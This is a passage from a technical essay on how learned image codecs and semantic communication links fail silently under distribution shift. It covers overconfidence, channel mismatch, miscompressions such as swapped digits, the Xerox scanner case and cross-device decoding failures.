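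*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class of a particular form rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares older and newer image classifiers. The older ones were overconfident, and became extremely so as the shift grew more severe. The newer ones were underconfident on familiar images, so a shift brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, a naturally shifted test set, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and grew by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

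Even so, shifts generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations, though the newer models started lower and their confidence rose much less. This advantage did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where the type of network mattered more than its generation. For models that predict quantities, *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) reports that overconfidence under shift remains common. High confidence on shifted data is therefore a frequent but not universal fault, so engineers have to measure it for their own model and data.

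Another safeguard uses a generative model, which learns a probability density for whole images, to reject any frame with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured densities in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model gave a typical house number a log density about 3,300 bits higher than that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

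*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) attributes the paradox to the difference between the densest images and typical ones. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent values from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The densest image has every value at zero, which is a uniform grey. In a typical image, the squared values add up to about 3,072, so a uniform grey practically never occurs. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the paradox arises particularly when the new data are simpler than the training data. Fog at the junction makes frames simpler, which could raise their density for the same reason that, in the previous section, it reduced the number of bits sent.

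Researchers have since tried many corrections. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists likelihood ratios, adjustments for image complexity and typicality tests, among others. Raw likelihood is still a weak signal. Javid and colleagues tested it with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, on 12 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. On average, it ranked a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Their own detector, which does not use likelihood, averaged 90% but scored only 54% on one pair. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still cites the paradox as the reason generative models perform poorly compared with dedicated discriminative detectors.

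### What routine checks measure

Most systems lack even these safeguards and check only whether the data arrived and whether the output has the right form. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system can fail to convey meaning while packet delivery and bit errors stay within acceptable limits. The table applies six common checks to the junction. The bit error rate and the checksum apply only when the link sends the latent as bits, which the analogue design of Bourtsoulatze and colleagues does not.

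| Check | What it measures | A semantic error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bit error rate | Share of bits that the channel changes | The encoder leaves a pedestrian out of the latent, and every bit arrives correctly |
| Checksum | Whether the received packet matches the one sent | A decoder from another version misreads an intact latent |
| Latency | Time from capture to display | An empty crossing appears on time while someone is standing on it |
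| Format validity | Whether the picture opens and has the right size and range of values | A sharp picture of the right size shows an invented cyclist |
| Mean reconstruction error | Average pixel difference from the original, where someone has the original | A distant pedestrian disappears |
| Mean confidence | Average probability that the model assigns to its own answers | Confident mistakes, or doubts confined to a few frames |

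The mean reconstruction error comes closest to measuring content, but it weights each object by its area. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 600 pixels of a 640 by 480 frame (0.2% of the picture), and those pixels differ from the road behind by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Losing the pedestrian adds 0.00018 to the frame's mean squared error. If the error is normally 0.00100 and one frame in a hundred loses a pedestrian, the average over all frames rises to 0.001002.

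Averages can also hide a failure in a small group of frames when the mix of frames changes. Suppose the link answers the operator's question correctly in 99% of day frames and 90% of night frames, and a fifth of all frames are night frames. Overall accuracy is 97.2%. In summer, night accuracy falls to 75% while day accuracy stays the same, but only 8% of frames are night frames. Overall accuracy is then 97.1%, so a dashboard that shows only this figure would barely change, although the error rate at night has more than doubled.

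The control room would also need verified answers to compute that figure, and these usually arrive late, if at all. It cannot compute the reconstruction error either, because it has no originals. Blau and Michaeli recommend judging a reconstruction both by comparing it with the original and by rating how natural it looks. The control room can only do the second, and a decoder trained for realism has already learned to score well on a very similar measure.

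*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that an additional check on the available signals could detect from failures that no function of those signals could detect. A cyclist who vanishes from only some reconstructions may be a failure of the first kind, if the latent still contains the cyclist. For the control room, the faulty lamp in example 2 is a failure of the second kind, because the latent contains no trace of it. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public incidents with AI systems as silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them, weeks to months later. The sample is small and cannot include failures that nobody discovered, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often failures are silent in general.

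### The Xerox scanners

Arguably, none of this is peculiar to learned models. In 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox WorkCentre and found that the scan gave the wrong area for some rooms. The Recycler's *Xerox MFPs and scanners can alter numbers on scanned documents* (2013) reports that he had switched off text recognition, so the machine was only supposed to copy an image. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* describes 21.11 becoming 14.13 and sixes becoming eights.

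The cause was a compression method called JBIG2. According to Kriesel's explanation in *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents*, the scanner built a dictionary of image patches it had matched as similar, and reused a stored patch in place of the original if the resulting error was not too high. A small, blurred 6 could be close enough to a stored 8 that the scan contained a crisp, well-formed 8 instead. The file opened normally and would have passed a checksum. The error was discovered because the numbers were inconsistent with each other. Digital Trends' *computer scientist discovers alarming issue with xerox scanners* reports that the plan gave one room about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it 14.

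The fault also involved something like a distribution shift. Xerox said that substitution was possible in "stress documents", with small type, stray pixels or repeated scanning, but unlikely in normal documents at factory settings. The anonymous Slashdot post *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings* reports that Kriesel reproduced the fault at those settings after a Xerox vice president had denied that this could happen.

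The objection is therefore right about much of the problem. Any lossy system can discard content that matters, fill the gap with something well formed and deliver it to a person who has no original to compare it with. A digital radio link fails visibly when its signal becomes too weak, but conventional systems do not always do so. Bajaj's own examples include Horizon, the UK Post Office's conventional accounting software, whose false discrepancies contributed to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters.

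Learning widens the range of possible substitutions. The scanner could only reuse patches from its dictionary, but a generative decoder can produce a pedestrian who resembles nobody in the frame. Learning also ties the output to a training set. The scanner's matching rule was not learned from a set of documents, but the camera link can start to fail because the street has changed, even if the equipment has not. Learning also makes the fault harder to locate. Engineers could trace the swapped digits to a matching rule and its tolerance, and Xerox announced a software fix. A trained decoder that omits pedestrians usually has no single rule to correct, because its behaviour depends on millions of parameters that also produce its correct pictures.

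## Evidence from semantic communication links

In a conventional digital link, one program compresses a picture into bits and another adds redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors. Shannon proved that, for a large class of links, engineers lose nothing by designing these two steps separately, but only in the limit of very long blocks of data. *Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues, 2024) notes that all of today's digital systems rely on this separation. Semantic communication sends only what the receiver's task needs. Deep joint source-channel coding (deep JSCC), which the junction camera's link uses, replaces both steps with one trained encoder and one trained decoder.

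### How the two ends learn together

Each training step sends a small batch of images through the whole link. The encoder turns an image into k complex numbers, z̃, and then rescales them so that the average transmission power is P:

z = √(kP) × z̃ / ‖z̃‖.

The next layer of the network imitates the channel. It has no adjustable weights and only adds random noise w or, for a fading channel, also multiplies the signal by a random gain h, so that ẑ = hz + w. Training works backwards from the loss to find how a small change in each weight would alter it. To reach the encoder's weights, this calculation has to pass through the channel layer, so designers need a differentiable channel model, which a real street with interference does not provide.

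Hong, Park and Kim (2026), in *A Survey on Robust Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communications*, set out the losses for the two main uses. A link that reconstructs pictures minimizes L_rec, the expected distance between x and x̂ described earlier. A link that carries out a task minimizes

L_task = E[ ℓ(y, ŷ) ],

where y is the correct answer, ŷ is the decoder's answer and ℓ is typically the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the correct answer. In this case the decoder need not draw a picture at all. A link that does both minimizes λL_rec + (1 − λ)L_task, with λ between 0 and 1.

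The choice between a task loss and a reconstruction loss matters for small objects. If the decoder gives a probability of 1% to a pedestrian who is there, the task loss is 4.6, whether the pedestrian fills the frame or covers 600 pixels. Missing the smaller pedestrian would hardly change the reconstruction loss.

### The cliff and the slope

Suppose a conventional link can use the channel 512 times to send each 32-by-32-pixel colour picture. An ideal error-correcting code carries log₂(1 + SNR) bits per use, which is 3.46 bits at 10 dB and 2.06 bits at 5 dB. An engineer who designs for 10 dB therefore compresses each picture to 1,771 bits. If the SNR falls to 5 dB, the channel can carry only 1,053 bits, so error correction fails and the receiver has nothing to decompress. If the SNR rises to 20 dB, the channel can carry 3,409 bits, but the transmitter still sends 1,771 and the picture gets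 no better. Engineers call the collapse the cliff effect and the missed improvement the levelling-off effect.

A picture lost to the cliff effect is easy to notice. Bourtsoulatze and colleagues replaced such pictures with a uniform average colour in their simulations. Lee, Hu and Kim (2023) used an image of zeros in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with Iterative Source Error Correction*.

Learned links degrade gradually. According to *DeepJSCC-f* (2019), the receiver can still recover recognisable images at SNRs far below the training value. Bourtsoulatze and colleagues attribute this to the encoder placing similar images at nearby points, so that a noisier latent still decodes to something like the original. I think this is useful but risky, because the image most similar to a crossing with a distant pedestrian may be the same crossing without one. Extra noise could then make the decoder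 produce a recognisable picture of the wrong scene.

A gradual decline can still be large. The decoder in example 1 outputs 0.8y, which is the best rule when the noise variance is 0.25 (an SNR of 6 dB). For a noise variance of v, its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.64v, which is 0.20 at 6 dB, 0.68 at 0 dB and 2.60 at −6 dB. The error rises without a cliff, but at −6 dB it is 2.6 times the error of a decoder that always outputs zero, which is 1.00.

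Measurements on images also support this. Most of these studies score pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. A loss of 3 dB roughly doubles the squared error. *Joint Task and Data Oriented Semantic Communications* (2023) tested a deep JSCC link trained at 10 dB on a 5 dB channel. The link's pictures were about 6.6 dB worse than those of the paper's own scheme, which keeps compression and error correction separate. They were about 5 dB worse than those of BPG, a conventional image format, which is about three times the squared error.

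Both competing schemes used an ideal error-correcting code. With a practical code, the performance of the paper's own scheme dropped sharply at low SNR. The paper attributes the learned link's deficit to the SNR mismatch, but the figures compare different designs, so they don't isolate the effect of the mismatch.

Bourtsoulatze and colleagues describe their link as robust to changes in the channel, whereas Hong and colleagues warn that a mismatch can severely degrade performance. The two descriptions are compatible because Bourtsoulatze and colleagues compare their learned link with a digital link that collapses, while Hong and colleagues compare a mismatched learned link with one that suits the channel.

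Training on a range of SNRs helps somewhat. In *Deep Joint Source Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission with OFDM* (2021), models were tested from 0 to 20 dB. One trained at 5 dB did better at the lower end of that range, and one trained at 15 dB did better at the upper end. Training at random SNRs gave more balanced results. Hong and colleagues note that a model trained this way generally does worse than one optimized for the actual channel.

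A mismatch in one part of the latent can also degrade another part. Burth Kurka and Gündüz (2020), in *Bandwidth-Agile Image Transmission with Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, sent each image as a base layer followed by a refinement layer. When training and test conditions matched, the refinement raised the PSNR by 2 to 3 dB. The gain shrank when the test SNR fell below the training SNR, because the base picture no longer looked like those the refinement layer was trained to improve.

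### When the channel is better than in training

Mismatch also limits quality when the channel is better than it was in training. In the tests by Bourtsoulatze and colleagues, quality rose at first as the SNR exceeded its training value, then levelled off because training had already fixed how much the encoder compressed. The decoder in example 1 behaves similarly. At 20 dB its error falls to 0.046, but a refitted decoder would reach 0.0099, because the old one still shrinks every value by a fifth, as suited the noisier training channel. *Joint Task and Data Oriented Semantic Communications* reports a similar limit for images. A deep JSCC link trained at 3 dB and tested at 12 dB was about 4.3 dB worse than the paper's own scheme, which used a practical code in this comparison.

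Lee and colleagues trained separate models at SNRs of 1, 7 and 13 dB for large photographs, and 0, 5 and 10 dB for small ones. When the test SNR was higher than the training SNR, the ordinary decoder's pictures stayed about the same or became blurrier.

A slower decoding method recovered the missing detail from the same signal, so the detail had reached the receiver. The method repeats a cycle 50 times: it decodes the latent, re-encodes the result, compares that with the received signal and adjusts the latent. A second network, trained to remove noise from latents, keeps the adjustments plausible. In one test, a 7 dB model ran on a 1 dB channel, and the picture moved closer to the original while its re-encoded version moved further from the received signal. Close agreement with the received signal is therefore not a reliable sign of a good picture on a poor channel.

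Control room operators who saw a strong signal but a blurry picture would probably blame a dirty lens, and no one would suspect that the link was better than the conditions the decoder was trained for.

### Other changes in the channel

In multipath propagation, radio waves reach a receiver both directly and by reflection from walls and vehicles, and the copies interfere. A new building can change the number of paths without changing the average SNR. The study of OFDM, a technique that splits a signal across many frequencies, trained its method with one number of paths and tested it with others, at 5 and 15 dB. The method was relatively insensitive to the change. This is encouraging, but the test varied only one parameter of a simulated channel.

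The shape of the noise can also change while the SNR stays the same. Lee and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with Laplace noise of the same variance. Laplace noise has more very small and very large values. Neither end of the link had any information about the change, and measuring only the SNR would not have revealed it in either kind of link. The conventional link produced worse pictures than it had under Gaussian noise. The learned link's pictures scored better on perceptual measures than the conventional link's, and the iterative method improved them further. Many of the adaptive designs that Hong and colleagues survey take the estimated SNR as their only information about the channel, so they could not have adapted to this change.

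### When the images change: the information-bottleneck study

The experiments so far changed the channel. Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck*, changed the images, on a link that sends only what a classifier at the other end needs. They distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar data. Domain-shifted data contain known objects with different incidental features, such as a horse on snow when the training horses stood on grass. Semantic-shifted data contain objects outside the training classes, such as a deer. (This "semantic shift" is a property of the input, unlike semantic degradation, which is a property of the output.)

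Their hardest test uses coloured handwritten digits. They changed 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The typical colour for each label appeared in 90% of cases in one training set, 80% in another, and only 10% in the test set. If the colours follow the altered labels and the two training sets are equally large, a classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Training therefore favours colour, just as it favoured the crossing signal over a person's outline in an earlier example.

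Li and colleagues' method trains the encoder and decoder to minimize

−I(Y; Ẑ) + β I(X; Ẑ) + λ I(Y; D | Ẑ).

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a received latent Ẑ that reveals the label Y. The second penalizes everything that Ẑ reveals about the image X, which keeps the transmission short. These two terms form the information bottleneck. A short latent may well keep the colour, however, because colour takes less information to describe than shape. The third term therefore penalizes any latent for which the correct label depends on which training set D the image came from. This penalizes a latent that relies on colour, because a given colour is stronger evidence for the label in the 90% set than in the 80% set.

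Li and colleagues approximate the third term because it can't be computed exactly. For each training set, they measure how steeply the loss would fall if the decoder's weights changed to suit that set alone, and penalize the square of that slope. The penalty is zero only if the same decoder is at a minimum for every set.

The following accuracies are for a channel quality of 10 dB in both training and testing.

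| Link | Coloured digits | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deep JSCC, no shift | 72.09% | 90.22% |
| Plain deep JSCC, shifted test images | 13.44% | 71.89% |
| With the bottleneck only | 18.20% | 75.37% |
| With an invariance penalty only | 62.64% | 83.19% |
| With both | 64.64% | 87.37% |

The plain link's 13.44% is close to the 10% that colour alone would give. Most of the recovery comes from the invariance penalty, and the bottleneck adds a few points. A second table in the paper lists 85.39% instead of 87.37% for the full method on coloured objects, so its advantage there may be smaller.

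Li and colleagues also trained links at one channel quality and tested them from −5 to 25 dB. On the coloured digits, links trained without the invariance penalty became less accurate as the channel improved, because the misleading colour arrived more clearly.

On a noisy link, sending only the right feature does not make one decoder right for every street. In a simplified version of the problem from Li and colleagues, the best decoder for such an encoder multiplies what it receives by σ_d²/(σ_d² + σ_c²), where σ_d² is the variance of the feature and σ_c² is the variance of the channel noise. This is the factor of 0.8 in example 1. Without noise, it equals 1 whatever the feature's variance, but with noise it depends on how widely the feature varies at each location.

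For semantic-shifted data, the method aims to flag the image instead of giving an answer. During training, it gives each class its own bell-shaped region of the latent space and pushes the regions apart. After training, it measures how well a received latent fits each region and flags the image if the best fit is below a threshold. Li and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is how often the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one.

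With a model trained on CIFAR-10 at 20 dB, the AUROC for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, was 94.98% on a 10 dB test channel and 96.42% on a 20 dB one. For ImageNet images, it was 97.98% at 10 dB and 98.62% at 20 dB. An existing detector, ODIN, attached to a plain deep JSCC link reached 86.09% to 89.00% on LSUN. Handling both kinds of shift with one model lowered accuracy slightly, from 68.62% to 66.07% on the coloured digits at 20 dB.

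These results have two weaknesses. The method uses no test data in training, but Li and colleagues chose its settings by checking performance on the test domain, which an engineer cannot do before a shift happens. The detection figures also cover only new kinds of image, so they do not show whether the alarm would respond to recoloured digits, the shift that cut the plain link's accuracy to 13%.

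### Knowledge bases that drift apart

Writers on semantic communication often explain failures in terms of knowledge bases, the facts and associations that each end uses to encode or interpret messages. In a learned link, most of this knowledge is in the weights of the two networks. *Transceiver Cooperative Learning-aided Semantic Communications Against Mismatched Background Knowledge Bases* (2023) gives the example of a transmitter that covers cars, ships and birds and a receiver that covers cars, ships and planes. If each end numbers its classes from 1 to 3 in that order and the transmitter sends a 3 for a bird, the receiver reports a plane even though the 3 arrives intact.

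*6G Networks* (2020) distinguishes syntactic errors, where the received symbols differ from those sent, from semantic errors, where the received message is not equivalent to the original. A syntactic error need not change the meaning, since a reader who knows English can correct a misspelt word. Conversely, *A Survey on Semantic Communications for Intelligent Wireless Networks* (2022) points out that a receiver can decode every symbol correctly and still misinterpret the message if its knowledge differs from the transmitter's. A receiver that corrects "bird" to "plane" uses its knowledge in the same way as one that corrects a spelling mistake, and whether the correction is right depends on whether that knowledge still matches the transmitter's.

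Designers expect knowledge bases to change. *Machine Learning for Large-Scale Optimization in 6G Wireless Networks* (2023) describes the sender and receiver as constantly updating their knowledge bases by self-learning. Communication requires both knowledge bases to contain whatever the current message involves. If the camera learns from its own junction and the control room learns from fifty, their knowledge bases can diverge even without a faulty update. The survey adds that misunderstandings caused by channel noise are hard to distinguish from those caused by mismatched knowledge. Resending the same frame, the test suggested earlier for consistent errors, should help tell them apart.

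This account helps describe failures, but it is based on definitions and examples. An engineer can't use it to determine how far two knowledge bases can differ before the operator gets wrong answers.

### Drift alarms and deliberate manipulation

Someone with access to the scene, the channel or the data for the next update could also change the link's behaviour deliberately and gradually. A drift alarm compares recent inputs or latents with a reference set and responds to the difference. If lens wear and deliberate interference produce the same latents, an alarm that uses only latents will respond identically to both. Making it more sensitive would detect the change earlier but would not help identify the cause.

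The reference set needs protection for the same reason. Engineers often refresh it with recent data so that seasonal changes don't trigger the alarm. But this also builds any other slow change into the reference set, including one that somebody is causing. Keeping a fixed, verified set of examples alongside the refreshed one makes the accumulated change visible.

To find the cause, an engineer needs evidence from outside the model, such as an inspection of the lens, images from a second camera, or records of who changed the software and where the training data came from. If the engineer retrains on the drifted data before checking their origin, the new model may learn whatever the manipulation was meant to teach it.

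### What the experiments measured

The experiments by Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka, Lee, Li and their colleagues all used simulated channels, which let a researcher change the SNR and nothing else. A real link may be affected by fading, interference and worn hardware in the same week, and these studies give little idea of how the effects combine. There is also no long operating record to show this, because today's digital systems still separate compression from error correction.

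Pixel error is the usual proxy for meaning. Losing the distant pedestrian in the earlier example would lower a frame's PSNR only from 30.0 to 29.3 dB. The mismatch tests show far larger gaps, of 4 to 7 dB, but a uniform loss of sharpness could produce them without hiding anyone. Lee and colleagues add three perceptual measures. One of these, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the whole set of reconstructions with the whole set of originals. It is close to Blau and Michaeli's measure of realism, and it would hardly change if one person were missing.

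Some studies measure performance on a task. *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Retrieval* (2019) sends a picture of a person so that the receiver can find the same person in a database. Networks trained at 0 or −3 dB gave satisfactory accuracy over a wide range of SNRs, although the link needed at least 10 dB to match the accuracy achieved without a noisy channel. *Wireless Image Retrieval at the Edge* (2020) also found that accuracy declined gradually when training and test SNRs differed, and describes this as the first demonstration of gradual decline for a task instead of picture quality. As accuracy declines, the receiver picks the wrong person more often, and its output has the same form whether the match is right or wrong.

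Measuring how often failures go unnoticed would require a silent failure rate based on the link's own routine checks, which none of the four simulation studies reports. Li and colleagues come closest. Their plain link's accuracy on the coloured digits fell from 72% to 13% while the channel quality stayed at 10 dB, so a channel meter would have missed the entire loss. They do not report how confident the classifier was in its wrong answers, so it is unknown how many a confidence check would have caught.

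## Evidence from image compression and medical image reconstruction

A compressed image file normally reaches the decoder with every bit intact, so any error in the picture must come from the codec (the encoder and decoder together), the machines that run it, or an input unlike the training images. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), errors can't come from a learned encoder, because the physics of the scanner does the encoding and only the decoder learns from data.

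### The parts of a learned codec

Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, describe four parts. An analysis transform f turns the image x into a latent y = f(x). A quantiser rounds the numbers in y to a limited set of values, which gives ŷ. An entropy model estimates the probability p(ŷ), and the codec uses it to write ŷ in about −log₂ p(ŷ) bits. At the other end, an inverse transform g draws the reconstruction x̂ = g(ŷ). Training minimises

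L = R + λD,

where R is the expected number of bits, D is the distortion and λ sets how many bits a given improvement in quality is worth. Most modern codecs also send some side information, from which both ends work out probabilities suited to the particular image.

A distribution shift can affect every part of a learned codec. The analysis transform may drop an unfamiliar feature, and the inverse transform may replace it with a familiar one. A poorly fitting entropy model adds bits but doesn't change the content.

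Values can fall outside the range the quantiser was designed for. For example, a quantiser with four levels for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each covering a quarter of the range, has a mean squared error of 0.0052. If the values later spread evenly between 0 and 1.2, the highest level is still 0.875 and the error rises to 0.0133. Four wider steps would reduce it to 0.0075, but would raise the error on the original range to 0.0078, about 50% higher than before. In *Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning Compression*, Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021) prove that, for evenly spread values, minimising the worst-case error over both ranges requires some increase in error on the original range.

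### Tests on altered images

Lei and colleagues also trained codecs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In their main comparison, every image got 35.85 bits, so a shift could change the distortion but not the file size. Slight rotations, added noise and deliberately chosen perturbations could badly distort the decompressed digits. To counter this, they trained codecs on the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. Under large shifts, these codecs had much smaller errors than the standard one. They did worse on unshifted digits, and the loss in quality grew with the amount of robustness they were trained for.

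The best design for rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction estimated the angle, turned the digit upright and sent the angle separately. It used 7.17 bits for the angle and 28.68 for the digit, and had much lower error at every angle than a codec trained on worst-case rotations. This design works only if the designer knows in advance that the shift will be a rotation. A simpler method, mixing rotated and upright digits in the training set, did about as well as worst-case training and kept the error on upright digits very low.

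*Neural Image Compression* (Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a broader benchmark. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to two standard photograph collections, CLIC and Kodak, so Kodak's 24 photographs become 1,800 test images. The conventional codecs were JPEG, JPEG2000 and VTM, the test software for the H.266 video standard. The learned codecs, all trained on clean CLIC photographs, included a widely used 2018 design, several variants of it and the newer ELIC.

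The table shows how closely the codecs reproduced the CLIC images they received. The range covers different bitrates. PSNR is the pixel-accuracy score used for the radio links, and higher is better.

| Images | PSNR against the image the codec received |
|---|---|
| Clean | about 28 to 42 dB |
| Snow | about 22 to 40 dB |
| Glass blur | about 25 to 48 dB |
| Shot noise (random speckle), mildest | low 20s |
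| Shot noise, most severe | no more than 14 dB |

For shot noise, the severity of the corruption mattered more than the codec or the bitrate. Blurred images were easier to compress than clean ones, so this shift also reduced the error.

The low scores on noisy images are ambiguous because a codec can lose points for removing noise. A PSNR of 14 dB means a typical pixel error of 20% of the full range. If the noise is that large and a codec removes all of it, the codec scores 14 dB against the noisy image despite recovering the clean scene perfectly. Lieberman and colleagues therefore also compared the reconstructions with the clean originals. On shot noise, the learned codecs came closer to the originals than JPEG and JPEG2000 did. No codec removed the snow or the glass blur.

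Their explanation is that learned codecs tend to keep coarse patterns and discard the finest detail. They prove this for a simplified linear codec trained on natural images, where coarse patterns account for most of the variance. The lamp in example 2 disappeared for the same reason. Discarding fine detail removes speckle, but it could also remove the lettering on a distant sign. PSNR does not measure which detail was lost. On clean photographs, with both codecs at about 36.8 dB, the 2018 design mostly distorted the finest patterns, while JPEG2000 distorted coarse and medium ones more.

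To see whether the losses affected a task, the researchers tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on compressed pictures. With light compression, the learned codecs raised its accuracy on pictures with high-frequency corruptions such as shot noise, while JPEG and JPEG2000 lowered it. With stronger compression, JPEG raised accuracy but the learned codecs did not. Every codec lowered accuracy on the other corruptions, and the learned ones lowered it more.

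Lei and colleagues state that JPEG degrades less abruptly than learned codecs, but their experiments did not include JPEG. The classification results support this claim for snow and blur but contradict it for lightly compressed images with speckle. An engineer choosing a codec for the junction camera would need to know which kind of image corruption to expect.

Images also pass through several codecs as people edit them and share them on social media. Lu and colleagues warn that errors in learned codecs can accumulate over repeated encoding and decoding, because each reconstruction differs slightly from the images the next encoder was trained on. They add that robustness studies use such different perturbations and channel models that their results are hard to compare.

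### Miscompressions

None of these scores measures changes in meaning. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, looked for such changes directly. They define a miscompression as a reconstruction error that changes the meaning of an image or a detail in it. An error meets this definition if a person would describe the relevant part of the original and the reconstruction differently.

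One paper reports a visual inspection of 552 benchmark images compressed with five learned codecs. All five produced miscompressions. The paper concentrates on HiFiC and CDC, which use generative models to fill in detail, because their output looks deceptively authentic.

In one photograph, HiFiC changed the number 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The digits were clear, and human observers and Google's text-recognition software both read the same wrong number. In a JPEG file of the same size, about 158 kB, the number was hard to read, but people could see from the damage that they shouldn't rely on it. The crop containing the number covered 0.41% of the picture.

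Hofer and Böhme sort miscompressions by what happened to the signal. Amplitude errors change brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail. Geometry errors move, turn or stretch something, and shape errors alter its outline.

| Category | Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | A car with its brake lights on | The same car with its brake lights off |
| Amplitude | People in a park | The park without them |
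| Amplitude | A church tower with a cross | The tower without the cross |
| Geometry | A French flag | Something like graffiti on the wall behind |
| Geometry | A leaf | Something like a crack in the floor |
| Shape | The number 8 on a camera lens | The number 6 |
| Shape | Traffic lights with direction arrows | Round traffic lights |

A separate flag marks errors that affect symbols, such as numerals, road signs and religious jewellery. Small changes to a symbol can have large consequences. For example, a green arrow permits travel in one direction, while a round green light usually permits travel in any direction.

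Most miscompressions affected small details. Pictures of a single large object against a flat background were less susceptible. CDC more often destroyed text visibly, which is safer than replacing it with different text. CDC's decoder starts from random noise, and the researchers still found miscompressions when they varied that noise. Decoding a file several times may therefore not expose the error.

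The photographs were ordinary benchmark images, so these errors can occur without an unusual scene. A distribution shift would add to this baseline. The study does not estimate how common the errors are, and its results cannot show how much a shift would increase them.

Xerox scanners swapped digits without any learned model a decade before Hofer and Böhme called miscompression a new phenomenon that arose with neural compression.

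Unlike the control room, a camera still has the original picture when it compresses it. Hofer and Böhme suggest running a detector at that point and using more bits wherever it finds that the meaning has changed. When they tried ChatGPT as the detector, it mentioned the cross in the original picture of a church but not in the reconstruction. However, it described a watch the same way before and after compression, although the original watch showed the time and the reconstructed one appeared to be switched off.

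Some researchers consider neural compression unready for public surveillance and autonomous driving. Both uses are prominent in the case for JPEG AI, a standard for learned image compression.

### When two machines disagree

Learned codecs can also fail in obvious ways, and a much smaller mismatch is enough to cause this because of how an entropy coder turns probabilities into a file. In arithmetic coding, the encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into parts proportional to the probabilities of the possible symbols. It selects the part for the first symbol, divides that part for the second symbol, and so on through the last symbol. The file stores a number inside the final part. The decoder has to repeat every division exactly to recover the symbols from that number.

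Suppose the encoder gives the symbol "dark" a probability of 0.5000001 and the decoder calculates 0.4999999. A stored number of 0.5 then falls in the encoder's range for "dark" but in the decoder's range for "bright", so the decoder outputs the wrong symbol. Many codecs predict each symbol from earlier ones, so one wrong symbol also changes the later probabilities, and the rest of the file may decode to nonsense.

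Two machines running the same model can disagree like this because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Nonlinear Transform Coding* (2020) explains that a network's output depends on how the hardware represents numbers and how it divides the computation. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (Armstrong, 2026), which uses a language model to compress text, puts the difference at about one part in ten million and says it can make a file unrecoverable.

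He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Training Quantization for Cross-Platform Learned Image Compression*, measured how often this happens. They encoded images on a graphics card and decoded them on an ordinary processor, then did the reverse. Decoding failed for 12 of the 24 Kodak images in each direction. For Tecnick, a set of 100 larger images, it failed for 72 in one direction and 84 in the other. Larger images contain more symbols, so they have more chances for a mismatch.

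The remedy is to calculate the probabilities with whole numbers, which every machine adds identically. *Integer Networks for Data Compression with Latent-Variable Models* (Ballé, 2019) proposed networks designed for this. A method from He and colleagues instead converted a finished model to integers, which removed every failure but required 0.35% more bits for the same quality. *Device Interoperability for Learned Image Compression with Weights and Activations Quantization* (Koyuncu, Solovyev and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result for a codec submitted to the JPEG AI standardisation process. After conversion, the codec needed about 0.3% more bits and produced no failures across six pairings of encoding and decoding devices.

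Other designs send correction data with the file, which also uses extra bits. Developers have to solve the problem again for each new type of codec, and *Towards Practical Compression of 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) lists separate solutions for video, laser scans and three-dimensional scenes.

A checksum would still pass, but people usually notice the error because the picture is visibly broken. *Towards Reproducible Learning-based Compression* (2024) warns that a small difference can crash the decoder or produce significantly different data. If the first wrong symbol comes near the end of a file, the damage could be limited to a small part of the picture.

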